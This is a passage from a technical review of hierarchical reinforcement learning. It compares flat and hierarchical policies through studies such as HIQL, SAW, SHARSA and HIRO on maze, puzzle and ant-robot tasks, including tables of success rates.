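In the S-shaped maze, a flat policy that takes the current region as input can do everything the five options do. Each option runs exactly while the learner is in its region, so the action depends only on the current state. The flat policy needs one preferred direction per region, or five numbers, the same as the options. In pinball, each option weighs the five inputs differently, so the flat learner also needs a separate copy of those inputs for each region. The 12 options have 60 weights for every five in the single policy, and a flat policy with the 60 inputs can represent all the same behaviour.

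A flat learner with a separate set of weights for each region can also train the way IHOMP does, by evaluating the whole policy and then improving it in one region.

The ASAP method makes the equivalence explicit. Its policy is

π(a | s) = Σ p(i | s) σ_i(a | s)

where p(i | s) is the probability of using option i in state s, and σ_i(a | s) is the probability that option i takes action a. The learner picks an option afresh at every step, so this is a single flat policy with a particular internal structure.

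In an experiment on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, two options succeeded where a flat policy failed because the choice between them used state information that the flat policy lacked. Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, gave the flat policy no information about the state. They then used ASAP to learn two options with the same restriction, and a line dividing the states into a region for each option. One option always pushed right and the other always pushed left, and together they balanced the pole. The line depends on the pole's angle and speed, and a flat policy that pushed left or right according to the same line would behave identically.

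The IHOMP experiments therefore compare a small class of policies with a larger one. The near-optimal reference scores came from flat methods, Q-learning and approximate value iteration, which had richer representations and ran for a huge number of iterations. IHOMP also kept a detailed value function, with 1,000 stored values in pinball, alongside its 60 weights. A program that can store so many values probably has room for a better flat policy. The case for many simple policies is stronger when the training computer has plenty of memory but the finished policy has to run on a small device.

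Knowing the region is not enough to reproduce a hierarchy whose actions also depend on which option is running, as they do with the margin ρ. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) shows that this matters when estimating a policy's value from recorded data. A standard flat method applied to the policy that chooses a new option at every step finds the value of that policy rather than the value of the hierarchy that commits to its options.

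The running option acts as memory, which can make up for a policy whose observations leave out information it needs. Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets*, trained a small wheeled robot to fetch objects from two terminals. From its base, the robot couldn't see which terminal was empty, so they made the set of available options depend on the option that had just ended. Two options for returning from the green terminal used the same policy, but one was for when the terminal was full and the other for when it was empty. Only the first allowed the robot to go back there next.

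They proved that options with this rule can represent any finite state controller, a policy with a fixed number of internal memory states, whereas ordinary options cannot. For example, they cannot produce the endless sequence A, B, A, B when every observation is the same. An ordinary option that lasts several steps would use the same action probabilities at every step there, and the top-level policy has no record of what came before. Here, too, a flat learner could take the memory as an input. Their own program used one small network for both levels, with the index of the current option as one of its inputs.

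Hierarchy can also make the class of policies smaller. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the high-level policy in a goal-conditioned hierarchy can only use behaviour that some subgoal produces, just as a robot limited to a ready-made door-opening skill could not open a door that sticks if the skill didn't work on it.

### Neural networks

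A large neural network can represent very complicated policies, so hierarchy may have no misspecification to repair. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) notes that a single option that never ends can represent any policy if it is expressive enough. D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAC-MoE* that hierarchies that learn their own options sometimes collapse, so that one option runs for the whole episode or every option ends as soon as it starts. A hierarchy with separate networks for its levels may still be easier to train, but that explanation concerns training rather than representation.

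D'Souza and colleagues studied vehicles and legged robots that move between surfaces with different physics, such as dry and wet asphalt. In one simulation, they trained a driving policy for each of two kinds of dynamics, then tested the policies together in an environment that contained both kinds. The program was always given the correct dynamics and used the matching policy. This switching scored lower than using the first policy alone, and in the worst case the vehicle got stuck at a border, where the two policies kept sending it in opposite directions.

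Each policy had trained under only one kind of dynamics, so its training did not teach it where to cross into the other. IHOMP avoids this by rewarding the learner with the value of the state across the border. The published bound suggests that the accuracy of this value matters a great deal, since errors at one border affect every region that leads to it.

Their remedy was a mixture of experts. Several small networks each process the state, a router network decides how much weight each one gets at every step, and all of them train together. In simulated racing and walking, the mixture performed up to six times better than competing methods in unseen environments. It has specialised parts but no options that last over time, so it is a flat policy. The learner could not observe friction and other surface properties, so, unlike the maze, the problem was not fully observed.

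A larger class of policies can also be slower to learn. *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control* (2026) compared a policy that blends several bell-shaped distributions over actions with a policy that uses only one. The blended policy reached a higher return, but the single-distribution policy learned faster at first. Richer representations usually have this drawback, and IHOMP does too, since every option needs data from its own region.

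### Wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

Researchers also call a problem misspecified when the reward or the model of the environment is wrong, and they have proposed using options to deal with both. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2016) addresses wrong rewards. In simulated football, a striker had 150 steps to score against a goalkeeper while its team was losing 0–1. Its three options were to move to the ball, shoot, and dribble. The designers had added small rewards for sensible play, such as dribbling when far from the goal. A learner that maximised the average total reward collected some of these and then stood on the ball, scoring 1.7 goals per 100 episodes.

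The researchers then changed the objective to the probability that the total reward would pass a fixed threshold by the end of the episode. The small rewards could not offset the penalty for losing, so the learner had to find a better strategy. It scored 74.3 goals per 100 episodes. When the same method started from a 1–0 lead, the reward for being ahead was enough to pass the threshold, and the striker wasted time, using 142 of the 150 steps on average and scoring 1.3 goals.

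Both learners in the losing game chose among options, so the difference between them came from the objective. No flat learner was tested for comparison. The reward probably did not favour the wrong behaviour either. The successful striker averaged 6.3 under the designers' own rewards and the unsuccessful one averaged −0.3, so the unsuccessful learner had missed a policy that was better by its own objective. The follow-up, *Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017), describes the football result as an escape from a bad local optimum and uses "misspecification" only for limited features.

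*Learning Robust Options* considers dynamics that differ from those in training, as when a robot trains with one arm and then has to work with a longer one. For each update, the program computes the next value under several possible models of the environment and uses the lowest. In CartPole, the models differed in pole length, with five lengths drawn from between 0.5 and 5 metres.

The two simple options described above did not need this. They had trained only with a 0.5-metre pole but also balanced longer ones. Each covered about half of the state space, so a change in the pole's motion rarely put the learner in the wrong half.

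Mankowitz and colleagues trained one DQN on both CartPole and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up. The network alternated between partly solving one task and partly solving the other. With a separate final layer for each task, it learned both, but its performance dropped when the pole length or the mass of the arm changed, most severely in CartPole. Adding an update that assumes the worst case made it work over the whole range of lengths and masses.

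They call the two final layers options, though each runs for a whole episode and the task determines which one to use. The task is another feature that a flat network could take as an input. The worst-case update does not depend on options either, since earlier work had already built it into an ordinary DQN.

Training options for the worst case can let an extremely rare setting dominate what they learn, while training them on the average can leave them performing poorly in bad settings. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) tries to address both problems with a method that accounts for how likely each setting is and optimises for both the average and the worst cases.

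## Noisy value estimates in offline learning

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot explore, so hierarchy cannot help it by improving exploration. Hierarchical methods have still done well in this setting. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, argue that this calls into question the usual explanations of why hierarchy helps.

An offline learner has only fixed recordings, so if it overrates a cell, it can't go there and discover the error, as a learner that can act would. It keeps the error, and its final policy may depend on it.

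### A weak signal far from the goal

In the maze with a discount factor of 0.995, a cell 99 moves from the goal has a true value of 0.609, and a cell 101 moves away has 0.603. A learner standing between them has to tell which is higher, and an error of just over 1% in either estimate can reverse the order. The gap is small because the learner can undo a wrong move on the next step and arrive only two steps late.

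Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, calculated how often such errors lead to a wrong move. Their example is a corridor in which the learner moves one cell left or right and the goal is T cells to the right. Each step costs one point until the learner arrives, without discounting, so the true value V\* of a cell is minus its distance from the goal. The learner has only a noisy estimate:

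V̂(s, g) = V\*(s, g) × (1 + σz)

Here s is the cell, g is the goal, and z is drawn separately from the standard normal distribution for each pair of cell and goal. With σ = 0.1, an estimate is typically off by 10% of the distance.

Suppose the goal is 100 cells away. A flat policy compares the two neighbouring cells, whose true values are −99 and −101, so the signal is a difference of 2. The errors in the two estimates have standard deviations of 9.9 and 10.1, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(9.9² + 10.1²), or about 14. As a result, the flat policy moves the wrong way 44% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

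A hierarchical policy first compares two possible subgoals, ten cells to the right and ten to the left. Their true values are −90 and −110, a difference of 20, while the noise is still about 14, so the policy picks the wrong subgoal 8% of the time. It then compares its neighbouring cells again, this time by their distance from the subgoal. The difference is again 2, but the noise is only 1.4 because the distances are short, so this step also goes wrong 8% of the time. The chance of a wrong move is therefore at most 16%, using the same value function.

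For any distance T and subgoal distance k, the flat policy errs with probability

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

and the hierarchical policy with probability at most

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) ) + Φ( −√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives the results for T = 100 and σ = 0.1.

| Subgoal distance k | Wrong subgoal | Wrong move towards subgoal | Wrong move, at most |
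|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 24% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 44% | 44% |

The whole difficulty falls on the high level when the subgoal is one cell away, and on the low level when the subgoal is the goal itself. Replacing the subgoal distance k by T/k swaps the two terms, so the best distance here is the square root of T.

The bound is too pessimistic when noise is high. With σ = 0.2, the flat policy errs 47% of the time and the bound for k = 10 is 48%, which suggests no gain from the hierarchy. But a learner that wrongly picks the subgoal behind it and then wrongly steps away from that subgoal still moves towards the goal, so the two mistakes cancel out. They are independent in this noise model, which gives an actual error rate of about 37%, and about 15% for σ = 0.1.

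A learner that makes fewer wrong moves may still never reach the goal. The noise is part of the learned value function, so the learner repeats the same mistake each time it visits a cell. If it moves right from one cell and left from the next, it goes back and forth between them forever. With 15% of cells pointing the wrong way, it would encounter a wrong one about every seven cells.

Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the errors in neighbouring states may not be independent. A neural network tends to give similar states similar values, and so similar errors. If it overrated both neighbours of the learner's cell by the same percentage, their order would not change and the flat policy would choose correctly. Two subgoals 20 cells apart share less of their error. Shared errors between neighbours would therefore make the advantage of comparing distant states smaller than the formula suggests.

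### From the corridor to robots

The method that Park and colleagues built on this idea is Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning, or HIQL. It trains three parts:

1. A value function estimates how far any state is from any goal. It learns with one-step updates, in which the estimate for a state moves towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state.
2. A high-level policy learns to predict the state that the recording reached k steps later. Examples that made more progress towards the goal, according to the value function, get more weight.
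3. A low-level policy learns to reproduce the recorded action, with more weight on actions that made progress towards the state k steps ahead.

On one large-maze dataset with a simulated four-legged robot, HIQL reached the goal in 88% of attempts, compared with 51% for a flat method that learned its value function in a similar way. A hierarchy whose subgoal was the next state reached it in 49%, as expected from the first row of the table. In a maze twice the size, HIQL scored 53%, the flat method 22% and the next-state hierarchy 30%.

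The best subgoals were usually 25 to 50 steps away, and subgoals five steps away or closer did badly. The recordings in these mazes were 1,000 steps long. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, which falls within the best range, though this may be a coincidence.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the methods chose the right actions in image-based mazes where the right action is known. They found that errors in the value function grew with distance to the goal, as assumed in the corridor model. For goals at least 50 steps away in mazes that neither method had trained on, HIQL chose the right action 60% of the time and the flat method 48%.

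Another advantage of HIQL is that only its low-level policy needs data that includes the actions taken, so the rest can learn from recordings such as video. With action labels on a quarter of the recordings, it still scored 89% on the same large-maze dataset, though its score in the bigger maze fell from 53% to 38%.

HIQL picks a new subgoal at every step, so its action depends only on the current state and the goal, as a flat policy's does. Keeping each subgoal for longer made no significant difference. Its value function also learns from one-step updates, so neither commitment to a subgoal nor a shorter planning horizon can account for its gain over the flat method. The two methods differ mainly in how they turn a value function into a policy.

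### Half of the gap

Zhou and Kao tested whether the clearer signal accounts for the whole gain. They trained a flat policy with a learning signal based on subgoals. They had a high-level policy generate a subgoal for each recorded action, then used the value function to score the action by whether it brought the learner closer to that subgoal. If weak signals were the only problem, the flat policy should have matched HIQL.

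On a large maze with the four-legged robot, the flat policy trained with the clearer signal scored 55%. HIQL scored 90%, and a flat policy trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of value function scored 16%, so the clearer signal closed about half of the gap between them.

They traced much of the rest to the examples that the low-level policy learns from. Its training subgoals are states that the recorded agent reached a few steps later, so the recorded actions are usually a sensible way to get there. If the agent wandered through the room maze and happened to leave a room by the north door, its moves are good examples of how to reach the north door but probably poor examples of how to reach the far corner. They may also be poor examples of how to reach goals that the high-level policy imagines, since the agent may have been heading elsewhere.

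A learner can therefore find many more good examples for nearby goals than for distant ones. This advantage would remain even if the value function had no noise.

### Errors that add up

The corridor model takes the errors in the value function as given. One-step updates can produce errors that grow with distance from the goal, because each state's estimate builds on the next state's. If every update overestimates a state's value by 0.05 steps, the estimate for a cell 98 moves from the goal is off by almost five steps. With ten-step updates, the estimate passes through only ten updates and is off by half a step.

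Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on longer versions of the combination lock, with two buttons instead of four. The recordings covered every position and both buttons equally, so exploration played no part. One program used DQN with one-step updates, and another used updates that look 64 steps ahead:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₄ + (estimated value 64 steps later)

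On locks with 256 to 4,096 positions, the one-step program's performance fell much faster as the lock grew longer. Both programs fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step program's values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning rates hardly helped.

The 64-step program needed better data. Half of its recordings were runs of 64 correct presses, whereas the one-step program learned from separate presses. Park and colleagues chose the data that suited each program best, so the test compares the two at their best, but with different recordings.

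A lock with 4,096 positions has only 8,192 pairs of position and button, so a program could compute their exact values in a table. Errors accumulate because the network only approximates that table, so the result does not contradict the theorems showing that the horizon hardly matters to a flat tabular learner.

### A thousand times more data

When offline learning falls short, the cause could simply be too little data. To test this, Park and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks come from OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data that has 8 types of environment, 85 datasets and 6 reference algorithms.

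They chose three of its hardest tasks and made a fourth harder still. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes into place. In two others, the arm solves Lights Out puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Scripts produced the recordings by doing random things, such as moving a random cube to a random place, without regard to the test goals.

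To remove other difficulties, the researchers gave the programs exact positions instead of camera images and used no test goals that required skills missing from the recordings. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, flat methods generally improved with more data, which suggests that the recordings were good enough.

On the hard versions, more data barely helped most flat methods. SAC+BC, which combines soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, solved 17% of attempts at the 20-button puzzle with a million steps of data, 19% with ten million, 19% with a hundred million and 16% with a billion. It usually reached one of the five test goals and never the other four. A network about 35 times larger did not solve the problem either.

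Park and colleagues then separated two kinds of horizon. The value horizon is the number of updates that link a state to the goal. Looking n steps ahead shortens it without requiring a hierarchical policy. The policy horizon concerns how hard it is to map a state and a distant goal to the right action. In the room maze, a flat policy's next move depends on the layout of all the doors between it and the goal, while a low-level policy's move depends only on the current room. Subgoals simplify this mapping even if the value function is perfect.

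The table shows success rates in percent with a hundred million recorded steps, averaged over the last part of training.

| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat imitation | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| SAC+BC | neither | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step updates | value | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
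| HIQL | policy | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | both | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |

In SHARSA, the researchers' own method, a high-level policy that imitates the recordings proposes 32 subgoals, a value function trained with n-step updates picks the one with the highest estimated value, and a low-level policy imitates the recorded way of reaching it. SHARSA was the only design to make real progress on all four tasks.

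The best method in the humanoid maze was flat, though. Switching from one-step to 50-step updates raised SAC+BC from 36% to 91%, well above HIQL and SHARSA. The same change produced most of the improvement on the 20-button puzzle. Much of the gain that one might credit to hierarchy came from shortening the value horizon, which does not require a second policy.

The cubes are the best evidence for the policy horizon explanation. Flat imitation never succeeded, and hierarchical imitation succeeded in 26% of attempts. Neither uses a value function, so noisy values cannot explain the difference. Park and colleagues attribute it to the simpler mapping, but they did not run a separate experiment to isolate that cause, although they did for the lock. The better training examples that Zhou and Kao describe could also have contributed. SHARSA did not master the task, and its score fell from 36% with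 100 million steps of data to 21% with a billion.

### Several actions at a time

The drawback of looking n steps ahead is that an action's estimated value also depends on what the recorded agent did afterwards. If the agent steps towards the east door and then turns back, the first step gets a low value even though it was a good move. Park and colleagues note that n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

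One remedy is action chunking, in which a single policy outputs a sequence of n actions and the value function estimates the value of the whole sequence. In the example, the value function correctly assigns the low value to the sequence "step east, then turn back". *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) proves that the n-step return is an unbiased estimate of the sequence's value, provided the estimate for the final state is unbiased. The same return does not converge to the correct value when it is used to estimate the value of the first action alone.

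A chunk is a macroaction, so a policy that executes one cannot correct for a slip along the way. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies this as a source of bias. The recorded agent could react to what it saw in the middle of a sequence, so the recording may overstate what the sequence achieves when executed blindly. The paper gives conditions under which chunks are still preferable to plain n-step returns. Its method uses one length for the sequences that the value function rates and another for those that the policy outputs. Both lengths are fixed, although the best length may differ from state to state.

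A policy that outputs chunks commits to several actions at once, so it is not strictly flat, but it needs no subgoals or second policy. It can also serve as the low level of a hierarchy, as in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), where the high level plans subgoals.

### Training a flat policy on subgoals

Zhou and Kao's own method, SAW, uses subgoals only during training. It learns a value function like HIQL's and a small policy for nearby subgoals only. It then trains a flat policy for distant goals with two signals. The first is weighted imitation of recorded actions. The second pushes the flat policy towards what the small policy would do to reach a state that occurs a few steps later in the recording. This push is stronger when that state is closer to the final goal. The second signal dominates for distant goals, where the value function can hardly distinguish between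 single actions.

Once trained, the flat policy acts alone. The method takes its subgoals from the recordings, so it never has to generate one. This matters for the humanoid, whose state has 69 numbers. HIQL's high level predicts a short code instead of all 69. Zhou and Kao found that HIQL needed this code in the giant mazes, but that the same code made a low-level policy perform worse there.

The table gives OGBench success rates in percent with the standard datasets. The last column shows the highest score among the five other flat methods in their comparison, whose scores come from the original benchmark paper.

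| Task | HIQL | SAW | Best other flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 | 73 | 16 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49 | 46 | 24 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12 | 35 | 3 |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and buttons | 38 | 63 | 51 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, from images | 6 | 10 | 47 |

A flat policy can therefore match or beat the hierarchy on most of these tasks, which agrees with the argument that some flat policy is always good enough in a fully observed problem. But HIQL did far better than the ordinary flat methods in the robot mazes, and SAW, which uses a flat policy at execution, needed subgoals in training to catch up.

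On the task with image inputs, contrastive reinforcement learning scores best. It is a flat method that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal directly from the states that followed it in the recorded data, without basing one estimate on another. Value training broke down for both HIQL and SAW on that task.

SAW is also limited by its data. If the recorded agent took an inefficient route, the state it reached after 25 steps may be only ten steps away for a good policy, and SAW cannot generate a more distant subgoal. Zhou and Kao expect methods that generate subgoals to do better when recorded routes are poor.

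### Results from 2026

Newer work, both with and without hierarchy, has moved away from one-step updates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates for the humanoid maze with a billion recorded steps. DCRL succeeded in 93% of attempts. Multi-step updates reached 78%, and Monte Carlo estimates, which use the complete recorded outcome, reached 79%. The two hierarchical methods, SHARSA and HIQL, reached 42% and 25%.

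The comparison is probably unfair to HIQL. Several of the other scores are identical to those that Park and colleagues (2025) published after a million training steps, and HIQL improves with longer training. In their experiments with a dataset of a hundred million recorded steps, its score rose from 29% after one million training steps to 76% after five million. Multi-step updates still scored higher after five million, at 91%.

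The table lists DCRL among methods based on the triangle inequality, by which the distance to a goal is at most the distance to a waypoint plus the distance from there to the goal. A program can use this rule to combine two 500-step estimates into a 1,000-step estimate, with each 500-step estimate built from two 250-step estimates, and so on. About ten rounds of combination then replace 1,000 one-step updates. Subgoals shorten the learning problem here too, but within the value function.

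*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) criticises two-level designs because the low level follows a subgoal even when it is wrong, and because training the levels separately prevents them from correcting each other. It proposes a more unified policy that works through a sequence of subgoals, modelled on how language models reason in steps.

OGBench scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses versions of the tasks in which the agent trains for one fixed goal instead of learning to reach any goal it is given. Dataset sizes and training times also vary.

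The eight-cube task is still the strongest evidence for using a hierarchy at run time, because none of the flat methods in the 2025 study solved it. But that study did not test a flat policy trained on subgoals, and Zhou and Kao's cube tasks had at most three cubes and used far less data.

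## Ant robots in mazes: experiments that separate the explanations

Weak value signals may explain why subgoals help a learner that works from recorded data, but a learner that collects its own data also has to explore. In 2019 Nachum and colleagues tested which of the supposed benefits of hierarchy matter for such learners. They chose tasks on which hierarchical methods succeeded and flat ones failed, altered one part of the hierarchy at a time, and then gave flat learners some of its advantages.

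### Four tasks and HIRO

The learner controls a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, by choosing the torques at its joints. There are four tasks:

- In AntMaze, the ant walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- In AntPush, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the ant's own path, so it has to go around and push the block aside.
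- In AntBlock, the ant pushes a small block to a target position in an open room.
- In AntBlockMaze, it pushes the block to the end of a U-shaped corridor.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, the best hierarchical method in the 2019 study. HIRO's high-level policy sets a goal every ten steps, in the form of a desired change in position, and the low-level policy tries to reach it. Both levels learn at the same time from stored experience, which can go out of date because the low-level policy's response to a given goal changes as it learns. HIRO therefore replaces the old goal with whichever of ten candidates makes the current low-level policy most likely to take the recorded actions. This correction mattered most on the harder tasks. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar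 improvement using a new implementation adapted largely from the original code.

In the 2018 tests, HIRO's best policies reached the target 99% of the time in AntMaze and 92% in AntPush, while a single flat policy made almost no progress. VIME, a flat method designed for exploration, scored 0% and 2%. But VIME updated its policy only 300 times in 15 million steps, so it may have failed because of slow learning rather than poor exploration.

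In 2019 the researchers trained each method for ten million steps with five random seeds. HIRO, a version of HIRO that also relabels goals, and a method with five options could all do well. Two flat learners, one with multi-step updates and one without, made hardly any progress.

The hierarchical methods had some help from their designers, who built in a hint that the ant's position matters more than its joint angles. A flat learner gets no such hint. In the 2019 study, HIRO's subgoals were always changes in the ant's horizontal position. In the original version they also covered joint angles, but the designers gave position a much larger range. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) reports that when every dimension counted equally in the low-level reward, HIRO reached only the nearest of three test targets in AntMaze.

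### A reward that points the wrong way

None of the four tasks has a sparse reward. In AntMaze and AntPush, the ant's reward at every step is minus its distance to the target. In the two block tasks, the reward is minus the distance between the block and its target, according to *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

In AntMaze this reward is misleading. The corridor runs 16 units to the right, 16 up and 16 back to the left, so its far end is 16 units straight above the start, behind a wall. The reward is −16 per step at the start, about −23 at the first corner and −16 again at the second, so the ant has to walk two thirds of the way before its reward rises above the starting value. If it presses against the wall nearest the target, it gets about −12 per step, which is better than anywhere on the first two thirds of the route.

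The ant also practises on easier targets. During training, the target is a random point in the maze, often one where moving towards higher reward takes the ant the right way. The final test always uses the far end of the maze.

These experiments therefore concern learners that get stuck because the reward leads them into a dead end, not learners that never find a reward. The block tasks are closer to the sparse case, because the reward does not change until the ant moves the block. The theorems that limit total reward to 1 do not cover any of these tasks; for example, an ant that spends a 500-step episode at the wall collects about −6,000. Nachum and colleagues suggest that sparser rewards may call for other kinds of exploration, such as a bonus for rarely visited states.

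Later researchers built versions with sparse rewards. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) uses an Ant Maze and an Ant Push that give 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, in a smaller maze. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) keeps the distance reward for AntMaze and adds a separate task called "AntMaze Sparse". Two papers that report success on an ant maze may therefore have solved quite different problems.

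### Four possible benefits

Nachum and colleagues sorted the usual arguments for hierarchy by whether the proposed benefit is to training or exploration, and whether it comes from longer-lasting or more meaningful actions.

| | Actions that last several steps | Actions that mean something |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The high-level policy makes fewer decisions per episode, so rewards travel back faster. | It is easier to learn the value of moving to a new position than the value of a joint torque. |
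| Exploration | Random choices last longer, so the ant gets further from the start. | A random target position sends the ant somewhere, while random torques mostly cancel out. |

A random walker that repeats each choice for c steps typically gets √c times as far from its start as one that chooses anew at every step, or about three times as far when c is 10.

### Changing one horizon at a time

In ordinary HIRO, each high-level update spans ten steps, and the ant also keeps each subgoal for ten steps while collecting data. The researchers varied these two lengths separately.

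The training horizon mattered most in AntMaze and AntPush, where updates spanning only one step were not enough to solve the task. Longer spans all worked, but performance did not clearly improve with length. If the gain came from shortening the high-level problem, a span of ten steps should have beaten much shorter ones.

The exploration horizon made no difference in AntMaze, but in the other three tasks, keeping subgoals for longer tended to give better results. But even when the ant got a new subgoal at every step, it often made real progress, while the flat learners did not, so the length of the high-level actions could not explain the gap between hierarchical and flat learners.

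### A flat learner with borrowed experience

The next experiment separated the effect of finding good experience from the effect of learning from it. The researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each agent collected its own data, but 30% of the shadow agent's training data came from HIRO. HIRO should still do better if high-level actions make values easier to learn, but the shadow agent should catch up if HIRO's advantage comes from where it moves the ant.

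The shadow agent caught up in three of the tasks and fell slightly short in AntMaze. It needed multi-step updates to catch up, and three steps worked best. The flat learner with multi-step updates but no data from HIRO had failed, so both the updates and the data were necessary.

This is good evidence that a flat network can represent and learn these behaviours. It does not show that a flat learner could have found them, since the borrowed data came from an agent that was learning to solve the task. The 30% share was also tuned.

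Multi-step updates may have helped partly by giving distant rewards more weight. In the paper's formula, the discount factor applies once per update, however many steps the update spans. HIRO's default factor is 0.99. If the ant covers 0.3 units per step, the walk through the corridor takes 160 steps. With one-step updates, the discounted reward over the episode is then about −1,300 for walking and −1,200 for standing at the wall, so standing still is the better choice. With three-step updates, walking is better, at about −1,900 compared with −2,900.

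This would fit with how much the training horizon matters in AntMaze and AntPush, where the ant must first move away from its target. The effect is weaker in AntBlockMaze, which has a similar corridor, so patience can only be part of the explanation.

### Exploring without a high-level policy

If hierarchy helps by producing good data, a flat learner with a better exploration method should do as well as a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues tested two such methods, both with three-step updates.

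Explore & Exploit trains two agents that control the joints directly. One maximises the task reward, and the other learns to reach positions that a random process picks without regard to the task. Every few steps the program chooses which agent acts next, the task agent with probability 0.8 and the explorer with probability 0.2. Both learn from the same stored data. Like HIRO, the method involves learning to walk to positions, but it has no policy that decides which positions are worth reaching.

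Switching Ensemble trains five agents on the task reward and picks one at random to take control every few steps. The agents have learned different things, so they tend to go to different places, and keeping one in control for a while lets it travel farther toward one place. Wen and colleagues' learner explored in a similar way when it drew one possible maze and acted as if that maze were the real one for an entire episode.

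Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each did about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on AntPush. Switching every few steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

The researchers concluded that hierarchy succeeded on these tasks largely because it improved exploration. They judged that long actions helped training only through multi-step updates, and that meaningful actions did not help training. Both kinds of action helped exploration, even without a hierarchy. This is a fair reading, with two reservations. Neither replacement did well on all four tasks, as HIRO did. And Explore & Exploit still relies on the designer's knowledge that the ant's position is what matters, so it shows that the agent can do without a high-level policy, but not that it can do without subgoals.

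*SHIRO* (2022) supports the emphasis on exploration from within the hierarchy. It adds to HIRO a reward for keeping choices varied. The best version began to succeed two to four times sooner than HIRO in AntMaze, AntPush and a third task in which the ant must bridge a chasm with a block. HIRO often kept searching near its starting point.

### Separate networks

HIRO uses a separate neural network for each of its two policies, and the two flat exploration methods use a separate network for each agent. When the researchers merged each method's networks into one with several outputs, every method performed worse. The drop was largest for HIRO and Explore & Exploit, the two that combine reaching positions with solving the task.

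So part of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may come from separating different kinds of learning, which a flat learner can do too, as Explore & Exploit does. The flat learners in the first comparison were therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to time scales.

Hierarchies do not always need separate networks, however. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) describes a hierarchy that uses a single network for all its policies. An extra input, which adds only about 3% to the network's parameters, tells it which policy to act as. The designers chose this so that a graphics processor could handle all the policies in one batch. With billions of steps of experience, the hierarchy beat flat agents. Separation may matter more when data is limited, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test that.

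### Four rooms and a replay buffer

The idea of giving the flat learner the hierarchy's other advantages goes back at least to 2008, when Jong and colleagues compared options with a flat learner that used experience replay, meaning it repeated its learning updates on stored data.

One experiment used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and the only reward was at the goal. Three learners used plain Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first then received the four doorways as subgoals and learned an option for each by replay. The second replayed its data to improve its ordinary value estimates, with the same number of updates. The third continued with plain Q-learning. The first two learners improved sharply compared with the third, and by the same amount.

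In other tests, whether options helped depended on when and where the learner had them. A learner with perfect doorway options from the first episode did worse than plain Q-learning. Whenever it picked an option at random, it ended up in a doorway at least five steps from the goal, which undid its progress. Without options in the goal's room, the learner beat plain Q-learning from early on.

Options made no difference for optimistic learners, which start with high value estimates and so try everything before settling. One learner had an option that led to the goal by the best route, but it did no better than a learner with no options. It still had to try every primitive action often enough to find out that none was better than the option.

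Options did help when they replaced the primitive actions outside the goal's room. The learner then had to make decisions only in the doorways and the goal's room, and it learned very quickly. This is the same saving as in the theorems about ready-made options, and it depends on the same kind of knowledge, since someone has to specify in advance which rooms the learner can cross without primitive actions.

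Replay cannot explain the ant results, because the flat learners in the 2019 study used it too. Exploration can explain part of the results in both studies, but in the four rooms the options could either improve or worsen it.

### The case for credit assignment

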